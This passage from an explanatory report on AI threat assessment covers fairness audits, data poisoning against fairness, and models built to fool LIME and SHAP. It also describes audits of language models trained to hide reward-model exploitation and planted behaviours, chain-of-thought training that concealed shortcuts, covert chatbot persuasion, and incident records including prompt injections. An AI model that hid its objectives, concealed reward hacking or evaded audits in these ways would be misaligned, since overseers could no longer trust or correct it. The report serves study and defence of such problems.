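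The models' recommendations changed with the labels. They suggested advanced scans more often for patients labeled as high-income. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. The researchers found no clinical reason for differences this large.

This design does not require knowing the outcome of a case, so it could be used to analyse 1.7 million answers. However, it measures only the models' advice, not what happens to patients when a doctor reads it. The nine models are older than today's leading ones, so a hospital should repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

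The same method would have missed the bias in Amsterdam's Smart Check model, which never received an applicant's gender or ethnic background. Changing either would have left every score the same, so an auditor could have reported perfect equality even though the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often. If a model relies on substitutes for a characteristic, auditors need data on real outcomes for each group.

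### Making a model unfair on purpose

Schwartz and colleagues note that people can introduce bias deliberately. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Solans, Biggio and Castillo tested this with data poisoning. They designed records to make a model's errors differ between groups and added them to its training data. The attack worked both when they had full access to the model and when they knew little about it and designed the records using a substitute model.

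Mehrabi and colleagues reached a similar result in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2021) with two other kinds of attack. One placed false records close to particular people's records to change the decisions about those people. The other strengthened the link between a sensitive characteristic and the model's decisions.

Requiring a model to treat groups equally during training is a standard defence against accidental bias, but it can make the model more vulnerable to attack. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020), Chang and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled part of the training data could reduce the accuracy of such models more than that of ordinary models. In some cases, a model met the fairness requirement on its training data but treated the groups less equally on new data.

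These experiments affect how the welfare office in the earlier example should run its checks. If a clerk altered old results to make the model harsher on one neighbourhood, the model could still pass a fairness test on the same records, so the office needs a separate test set whose results a second person has confirmed. If the error rates of two groups suddenly diverge, the office should also check who has recently edited the records before assuming the change was accidental.

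### Justice and checklists

A critic can object to treating bias as a threat at all, because unfair treatment is a matter of justice and a threat assessment reduces it to an entry that someone can mark as complete. This objection goes further than the dispute over the scope of security standards, which is largely about who should do the checking. Amsterdam's team worked hard to equalise one number, but a team can do that well without ever asking whether a city should rank people who need help by how suspicious they look.

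Several works on bias support this objection. Schwartz and colleagues criticise "techno-solutionism", the belief that the right code can solve a social problem. Suresh and Guttag left out a checklist of remedies because it would suggest that general solutions exist. Even *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022), which adapts the methods of secure software development to harms such as discrimination, acknowledges its strong assumption that people can identify a harm and, with enough care, resolve it.

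Security work has practices that discussions of fairness often lack. Someone is responsible for each threat, has a deadline for dealing with it and must test again after a change. The British police had a measurement of the bias and a higher threshold that reduced it, but they dropped that threshold within a month and the regulator did not know. An assessment run like a security programme would have required a named person to approve the lower threshold, give reasons and set a date for reviewing it. With that record, others could have challenged the decision a year earlier, though the record would not have made the decision just.

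The reply is convincing for systems that an organisation has already decided to use. It does not answer the earlier question of whether to build a system, and a completed assessment could make that question look settled. The people the system will judge should have a say in that decision at the design stage, while the project is still easy to cancel.

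## Tests of whether assessors can understand a model

An audit can show that a model makes more mistakes about one group without showing why. For example, nobody could say for certain why the bias in Amsterdam's Smart Check reversed, and that unknown reason is part of the model's interpretability gap.

The gap does harm even if nothing else goes wrong. Suppose the welfare office in the earlier example investigates a woman because of a high score, and nobody can tell her what raised it. The cause might be a typing error in her rent, which she could quickly correct if she knew about it.

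The gap also keeps assessors from identifying other threats. If more tenants are wrongly flagged, the cause could be the new rules on housing costs, a worn scanner or a clerk who altered old results. Each cause has its own likelihood and remedy, so an assessor who cannot tell them apart cannot reliably rate any of them.

Polemi, Praça, Kioskli and Bécue noted in a 2024 paper that a lack of explainability can weaken cybersecurity, and vice versa. They recommended explanation tools for spotting bias and attacks, but observed that standard risk assessments do not yet include them.

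Assessors can ask for an explanation of a single output, such as why a claim scored 0.8. They can inspect the model's parameters and internal activity to find out what it has learned in general. They can also read the developer's disclosures about the training data, tests and known faults. These kinds of evidence do not replace one another, since a supplier might explain every score without revealing anything about where its data came from.

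### Explaining one decision

LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, explain a model's decision using only its inputs and outputs. For a welfare claim, either tool would make many copies of the claim with altered details, such as rent or household size, run them through the model and calculate which details affect the score most. LIME fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the score among the details using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

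Some of the altered copies describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with three adult children. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. The researchers built models that discriminated by race on real records, including the COMPAS records of defendants in US criminal courts, but used harmless details when a case looked artificial. They then counted how often each detail appeared among the three that the tools ranked as most important. The tools often ranked harmless details above race.

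*SHLIME* (2025) revisited the COMPAS experiment with combinations of the two tools, some of which revealed the bias better than the original tools did. Such combinations help against a known trick, but a developer who knew which one an assessor used could design a model to evade it.

A simpler check is to count the model's errors by group on real cases. A model that hides discrimination must still discriminate on those cases, so the counts would reveal it whatever the explanations show. The welfare office can use explanations to find a mistyped rent, but it should judge fairness from error counts.

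### Four teams and one hidden objective

Assessors can learn little about what a model has learned to aim for from explanations of its single decisions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a model's aim. They trained a language model to write whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, including by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They then trained it not to admit that it was doing this.

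Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They used behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into recognisable features. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, as an outside customer would, and did not find the objective.

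The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but one unsuccessful team is weak evidence, since its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams received both the parameters and the data, so the comparison does not show which made the difference. This matters to a buyer because a supplier may agree to share a model's parameters but is much less likely to share the data.

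*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another exercise in which prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly in tests. It also points out that human teams cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer.

### How often an automated audit succeeds

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor to get repeatable results. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that displayed it or documents that described it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess. These combinations gave 56 models, all based on the same openly available one.

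The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. These are some of the results:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
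| A helper that prompted the audited model to write a user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplied the opening words of the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| A tool that adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The improvement came from the helpers. When the agent had to use the same three prompting techniques without them, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it often ignored the techniques.

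One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits across two versions of the model. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped it do so.

Those tools did help with the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They lowered the rate by about four points among models with the stronger training. They also produced misleading evidence. Models adjusted to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. In another case, a tool correctly revealed features related to programming contests inside a model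 that cheated on coding tests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

The successful human teams had the training data and the agent never did, so this result does not necessarily contradict the human exercise, in which the team without access to the internals failed. The most effective prompting techniques also need more control than ordinary customers have, because many commercial services do not let them write the start of the model's answer or remove the conversation format. An assessor negotiating access to a supplier's model should ask for that control as well as the parameters.

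A success rate of 58% does not mean that an audit would find 58% of the hidden problems in real models. For the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and trained more strongly not to confess, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their models most resemble future commercial ones. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that develop by accident during ordinary training, but a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

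All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, but an assessor of a real model has to consider that it may have none. Suppose the assessor puts the chance of a hidden behaviour at 10% before the audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5% at a detection rate of 58%, but only to about 8% at the harder case's rate of 22.2%. A clean audit is therefore useful evidence, but it changes the assessment very little in the harder case.

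### Shortcuts missing from the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is far easier for an assessor to use than a model's internals. If a coding model writes that it will fake a test result, anyone can read it. But the text is useful only if it reflects what led to the answer.

A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added hints about the answers to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, but later results show how training can make the problem worse.

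Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

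A rough calculation shows how this could mislead an assessor. If the model takes 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentions about 89 of them. If the total then rises by 26%, the model takes 126 and mentions about 80. An assessor who counted only the mentions would report a fall of about 10%, and one who searched for the telltale words would report a much larger fall, although the model was taking more shortcuts.

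Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that set the penalties no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small, so the exact percentages may not apply to a full-size model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

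An assessor who relies on written reasoning should therefore ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised it, though the developer may not know. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases where Anthropic did this by accident ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). Redwood Research warns that such training could teach a model to make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake, and that later models could inherit the habit if developers train them on the affected reasoning. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report, which limits the damage to that assessment.

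Even a truthful "no" from the developer would not settle the matter. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which models were trained with a common kind of penalty for drifting too far from their earlier behaviour. The models learned to cheat on tasks while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve them.

Written reasoning can still give the assessor a strong lead, such as when a model writes that it is about to cheat. But reasoning that never mentions cheating is weak evidence of honesty, so the assessor has to check the work itself, for example by running the model's code on tests the model has not seen.

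Assessors may also have less reasoning text to read in future. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. An assessment method that depends on reading those steps would miss that reasoning.

### What developers disclose

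The developer is often the easiest source for what an assessor wants to know, such as where the training data came from. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers publish about foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. It scores each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses its main data sources, how much computing it used, and how it enforces its rules for users.

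| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest result as a reversal of earlier progress. IBM scored highest, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies published least about their training data, their use of computing, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

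Scores fell partly because the test changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time. But the newcomers cannot account for the lower scores of companies already in the index, such as Meta, which lost 29 points, and Mistral, which lost 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

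The rise in 2024 needs similar caution because the researchers began asking companies to submit reports that year, and much of the improvement came from facts that companies first published in response. Companies that prepare their own reports still score higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into taking part.

For a threat assessment, the details are more useful than the ranking. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A model trained on the test questions can score highly without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. A buyer who cannot rule out such overlap should write new questions to test the model.

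Access to a model's parameters does not replace disclosure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the models they were scored on, yet averaged only 30 points. An assessor could inspect those models' internals in detail without learning what data they were trained on.

A high transparency score does not mean a model is safe, since a company can earn points by openly describing a poor test. The scores also become outdated quickly. Those in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) are based on models including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

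Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined 13 organisations and found uneven progress in public reporting on the effects of their models. It also reported that developers increasingly share information in private, which voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage. Private disclosure can work well for a regulator, who may see more than a company would publish, but it doesn't help a welfare office choosing between two suppliers unless the office writes its own questions into the contract.

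### Whether high-stakes uses need interpretable models

Given these difficulties, some researchers would avoid opaque models altogether for serious decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also argued that models people can read directly are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the records are well organised.

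The welfare office could, for example, use a table that adds points for certain facts about a claim. A claimant could check her total and dispute a wrong entry. The table might also expose an attack. If a clerk had altered old results to protect claims from one branch, the table might subtract points for that branch, and a colleague could ask why.

Those who think testing behaviour is enough can reply that any harm to people comes from what a model does, however well anyone understands it. Doctors prescribe some medicines that work for reasons nobody fully understands, because trials have measured their effects. A readable model can also be unfair, so the office would have to count its errors anyway, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. Sheshadri and colleagues' results offer some support, since their best tools examined behaviour rather than internals.

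The disagreement is partly about which threats matter. Tests on ordinary claims are unlikely to reveal a planted backdoor, so an office can rely on these tests more if it trusts its supplier and staff.

The choice between a readable model and an opaque one also depends partly on how much accuracy the readable one loses, which the office can measure. It can train a points table and an opaque model on the same records and compare them on new cases. If the opaque model finds 80 of every 100 fraudulent claims and the table finds 78 with no more false alarms, the two extra cases hardly justify a system that nobody can explain to a claimant. For scores based on a few dozen recorded facts, it seems reasonable to require a readable model unless the developer can show that it would be much less accurate, and to measure errors by group whichever model is used.

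The office has no such choice for an assistant that reads claimants' emails, because no readable model can do that job nearly as well as a large language model. It would have to rely on behavioural tests and on limits to what the assistant can do. For example, it could let the assistant sort and summarise emails but give it no means of changing a payment.

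## Studies of harm to users and society

The welfare office's email assistant cannot change a payment, but a caseworker who reads its summaries every day may stop opening the original emails. This harm comes from people getting used to the assistant, and it can arise without any attack, even when the assistant works as its makers intended. Other harms matter only because so many people use the same system. A chatbot that shifted each user's political opinions very slightly would do no visible damage to any one user, but it could change the result of a close election.

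### Threats without a scale

There is still no accepted scale for measuring social threats. A 2024 paper by Polemi, Praça and two colleagues includes a table of common metrics for accuracy, explainability, fairness, reliability and robustness. An assessor could use the table to measure bias, but it has no metrics for addiction or misinformation.

None of the ten national authorities that answered the survey in Polemi and Praça's 2023 report for ENISA reported requiring AI-specific metrics. Some were waiting for guidance from the AI Act.

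Studies of harm to users and society use different measures depending on the researchers' field, such as changes of opinion, correct answers or scores on a loneliness questionnaire. There is no agreed way to convert a one-point change in opinion into an amount of loneliness, so an assessor can't rank these threats with the calculation that ranked a server outage below unequal errors at the welfare office.

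### Persuasion in one conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text for a typical 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the average change compared with a chat about something unpolitical:

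| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

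Those claims were about equally persuasive whether or not they were accurate, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it actually had. Operators therefore have to check a sample of conversations themselves, because they will miss most false claims if they wait for complaints.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

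When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The participants had also agreed to spend several minutes discussing a subject someone else had chosen, which people seldom do in ordinary life.

### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

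Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

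The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

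Three differences between the treatments help to explain this tenfold gap:

- Many people never received the covert argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Adjusting for people who did not receive the argument doubles the covert effect to 0.068.
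- The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14. These people were not a random group, so this figure is only suggestive.
- The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income compared with 212 in the open one, and they came up while the user was busy with something else.

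The two results are therefore compatible. A chatbot can be very persuasive when someone argues with it, but a company cannot make its users do that. If the 21 points faded as fast as the changes in opinion did in the British experiments, only about three would remain after several months.

Participants given the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it, though they used it just as much during the study. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to keep chatting, which probably made persuasion easier than it would be in an election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be persuasive.

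Even this large experiment did not establish whether the covert method affects votes. Among ten million users, a one-point shift would be 100,000 votes, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 160,000 to a gain of 370,000. A study of the same design would need about 37,000 people to finish it, instead of 2,566, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point effect, and few companies would run a trial that large for one entry in a threat assessment.

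### When the advice is wrong

An assistant can mislead people by making a mistake, even when it isn't trying to persuade them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third worked alone. The others could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

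People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it only about half the time, but when they did and it was wrong, they accepted its answer four times out of five. Having the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. In later experiments, the pattern held both under time pressure and when people were paid for correct answers.

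On these figures, people would still score higher on average with the assistant than without it if it were right in more than 36% of cases. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, the expected score is 71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*), compared with 45.8 without it. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would raise the score to about 69%, provided people used it in the same way. Over-reliance is therefore most serious where a single wrong decision can do great harm, because a high average score doesn't reduce the harm to the person affected.

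Professional training offers only partial protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions given to half of the doctors. These doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

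Telling staff to be more sceptical has a drawback too. In an art task described in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice cut people's scores from 0.51 to 0.34, and those who coped best with bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good. A more selective warning may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received AI suggestions, and those who also saw a traffic-light signal based on three other models' ratings of each suggestion scored higher. The signal would presumably fail when all the models make the same mistake.

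Evidence from working hospitals is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely distinguish them. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying what the chatbot wrote, but it does not show how they would respond to a serious error.

### Attachment to chatbots

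Studies of emotional dependence have to measure something that develops slowly and may affect only a few people badly. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. The study had 183 participants, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Overall, the chatbot had no effect on participants' loneliness or their relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

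The trial is useful evidence that companion chatbots don't harm most people who try them, but it was too small to rule out smaller or rarer harms. With about 90 people in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the effect of the open political conversation. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 500, there would be an 83% chance that none of 90 users was affected.

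The participants also did not choose the chatbot, and someone who downloads one out of loneliness and talks to it for a year may respond quite differently. Within the trial, people who wanted social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with others. A three-week trial also cannot measure the distress that some users report when a company withdraws a model they have talked to for months.

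*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measures four outcomes that an operator could also track: loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use. Heavy use alone does not explain how people fare, according to the paper. A company that tracked only hours of use could therefore flag contented users and miss someone who chats briefly but has stopped seeing friends.

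### What an assessment could record

Each of these threats can have an entry in an operator's assessment, although the entries differ a good deal in quality:

| Threat | Who is affected | When the operator can act | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | Users, and everyone affected by how they vote | Development, and any later change to the model or its instructions | Answers to the same set of questions before and after each change |
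| Over-reliance | Staff, and the people they make decisions about | Deployment, when staff learn to use the system, and throughout operation | The share of deliberately planted errors that staff catch |
| Emotional dependence | Mainly users looking for company | Design, when the team decides how human the chatbot should seem, and throughout operation | Regular voluntary surveys on loneliness, contact with others and difficulty stopping |

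Of these harms, over-reliance fits a threat assessment best. Suppose the welfare office's assistant summarises 1,000 emails a week and makes a serious mistake in 2% of them. If caseworkers miss four out of five mistakes, as in the puzzle experiment, 16 wrong summaries a week will influence decisions. The office can replace both assumed rates with its own measurements and check whether a new procedure reduces that number.

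A threat assessment should not rely on how often staff accept the assistant's work. People in the puzzle experiment accepted 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, those rates would give an overall acceptance rate of 92%, which sounds healthy but doesn't measure how many errors got through.

### Harms with no single owner

The office runs the assistant, employs the caseworkers and answers for their decisions, so it is clear who should act. No one has the same control and responsibility for public opinion or loneliness. A voter may use several chatbots and also read posts that other people wrote with AI. If five companies' chatbots each moved opinion by a fifth of a point in the same direction, the total would be a full point, but no company could detect its own share. Loneliness has many causes outside any chatbot, and an operator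 sees only what the user types.

Sometimes the operator is the source of the threat. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company is unlikely to list its own management among the possible attackers. Independent auditors can do more to detect this threat, because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, and they can regularly ask it the same questions and compare the answers.

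Some of these harms therefore seem to belong to public policy rather than a system's threat model. A public body can require data from several companies and pay for a trial with 37,000 people, and it has a better claim to make the political judgements involved. Persuasion is not harmful in itself, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasive AI could help small charities compete with richer rivals. They also warn that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company that decided which changes of opinion count as damage would be using that kind of power. Listing such harms in a threat model also has little practical use, because an engineer cannot fix "loss of social cohesion" as they would a stolen password.

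The AI Act bans some systems that manipulate people with subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerable groups such as children, regardless of the provider's own assessment.

Leaving everything to legislators would go too far, though, because they depend on operators for most of the facts. A reasonable rule is to assess a system for a social harm if the operator can measure that harm among its own users and reduce it by changing the system. Under that rule, the welfare office would assess over-reliance, and a company that sells a companion chatbot would assess dependence. Neither would have to estimate how chatbots in general affect elections or friendships. Both could keep dated records of every change to a model's instructions, so that public researchers who study those questions can match a shift in behaviour to its cause.

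## Incident records and surveys

The welfare office in the earlier example could only place the yearly chance of altered training records between 0.001 and 0.2. The office could narrow that range if it knew the rate of such tampering elsewhere, but calculating a rate requires both the number of incidents and the number of systems they could have happened to. Nobody knows the number of systems, and the incident count depends heavily on who compiles it.

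### Three collections

Human editors at a non-profit run the AI Incident Database. They work from news stories, court papers and other public documents, and give each separate event a number. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but they do not decide whether an allegation is true.

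The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automatic monitor instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that handles more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models pick out events in which AI caused harm ("incidents") or plausibly could ("hazards"), write the summaries, and merge entries that seem to describe the same event. The OECD does not verify the stories.

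The case studies in MITRE's ATLAS knowledge base are narrower, because they cover attacks on AI systems. MITRE labels each one as an incident or, if researchers or testers carried out the attack, as an exercise. They show how an attack unfolds, but MITRE chooses them as illustrations, so their number doesn't indicate how often attacks happen.

In mid-November 2026 the highest entry number in the AI Incident Database was 1828. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,600 entries in mid-September. Part of this gap exists because the monitor includes hazards, in which no harm has yet occurred, so its total is not a count of accidents. Eight of its 17 newest entries in mid-September were hazards, including a warning from China's minister of state security and a UN official's call for regulation.

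### What the entries are about

Atherton sorts the database's new entries by theme every three months. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped the 148 entries added from May to July, and an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 109 added from February to April. Adding the two together and merging a few small groups gives these totals:

| Theme | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
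| Scams and impersonation | 49 | 19% |
| Political misinformation and influence | 41 | 16% |
| Errors in legal, official and news documents | 29 | 11% |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 25 | 10% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 24 | 9% |
| Fake sexual images and related abuse | 23 | 9% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 23 | 9% |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or delusion | 20 | 8% |
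| Policing and other public decisions | 15 | 6% |
| Pricing, employment, profiling and gambling | 8 | 3% |

Most of these entries concern social threats. In the two largest groups, the AI usually did what its user wanted, and the victim was someone else. Attacks on AI systems are a small part of the record. The five cybersecurity entries from February to April involved a spam program, malicious add-ons for an agent, mass copying of a model's abilities, an agent that broke into a consultancy's AI platform, and a chatbot that helped steal government data. None involved poisoned training data. The May to July entries include two apparent attacks through a system's inputs: a hidden instruction in a Brazilian court filing, and a coded message that reportedly made a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens.

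Atherton warns against reading such groups as frequencies. For example, reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and then work backwards through earlier cases. Of the 25 political entries from May to July, 14 concern Kosovo. The table would have been different if he had looked into another country instead.

### Missing entries and double entries

Almost every entry starts with something public, usually a news story. A fake video of a famous footballer that makes the news in several countries is therefore more likely to be recorded than the case of a welfare claimant who spends weeks answering needless questions. Unequal errors between groups are especially likely to go unrecorded because they appear only when someone counts the errors for each group. The editors also find news in English more easily. Their searches of Balkan sources in early 2026 turned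 up medical scams from 2024 that the database had missed.

Companies also know about incidents they never publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically. A common definition of an incident would also help, because a company that used the broad definition in the report of NIST's May 2026 workshop would log more incidents than a company whose security team records only attacks.

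The Incident Database's rule on near misses creates another gap. When a robot starts to move dangerously, the editors count a near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Although the rule keeps out trivial events, it means the database cannot show how often built-in safeguards work.

Double counting raises the totals. The database's editors file later articles and lawsuits under the original incident's number, although they allow separate entries for a campaign and for individual events within it. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days, and acknowledges that later ones are likely to become separate events. Two of its entries for 12 September 2026 appear to describe the same call by company leaders to slow down AI development. Another entry, two days later, is about how Iowa will spend money from a legal settlement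 over earlier harm.

Counts by severity are even less reliable. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to rate the database's entries. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several models matched the experts' final, agreed ratings at least that well, but matching such low agreement is weak evidence that the models are accurate. The 0.31 figure is also imprecise because it is based on only ten incidents.

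The OECD's trends also don't give the welfare office the rate it needs, which is incidents per system per year. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk on the OECD's data, reports that the number of incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related events stays stable. The monitor's own page reports a falling share of AI news. Both shares use news coverage as the denominator. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) likewise tracks how much coverage each of 14 themes receives, which is useful for studying public attention.

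### Malicious files on model-sharing sites

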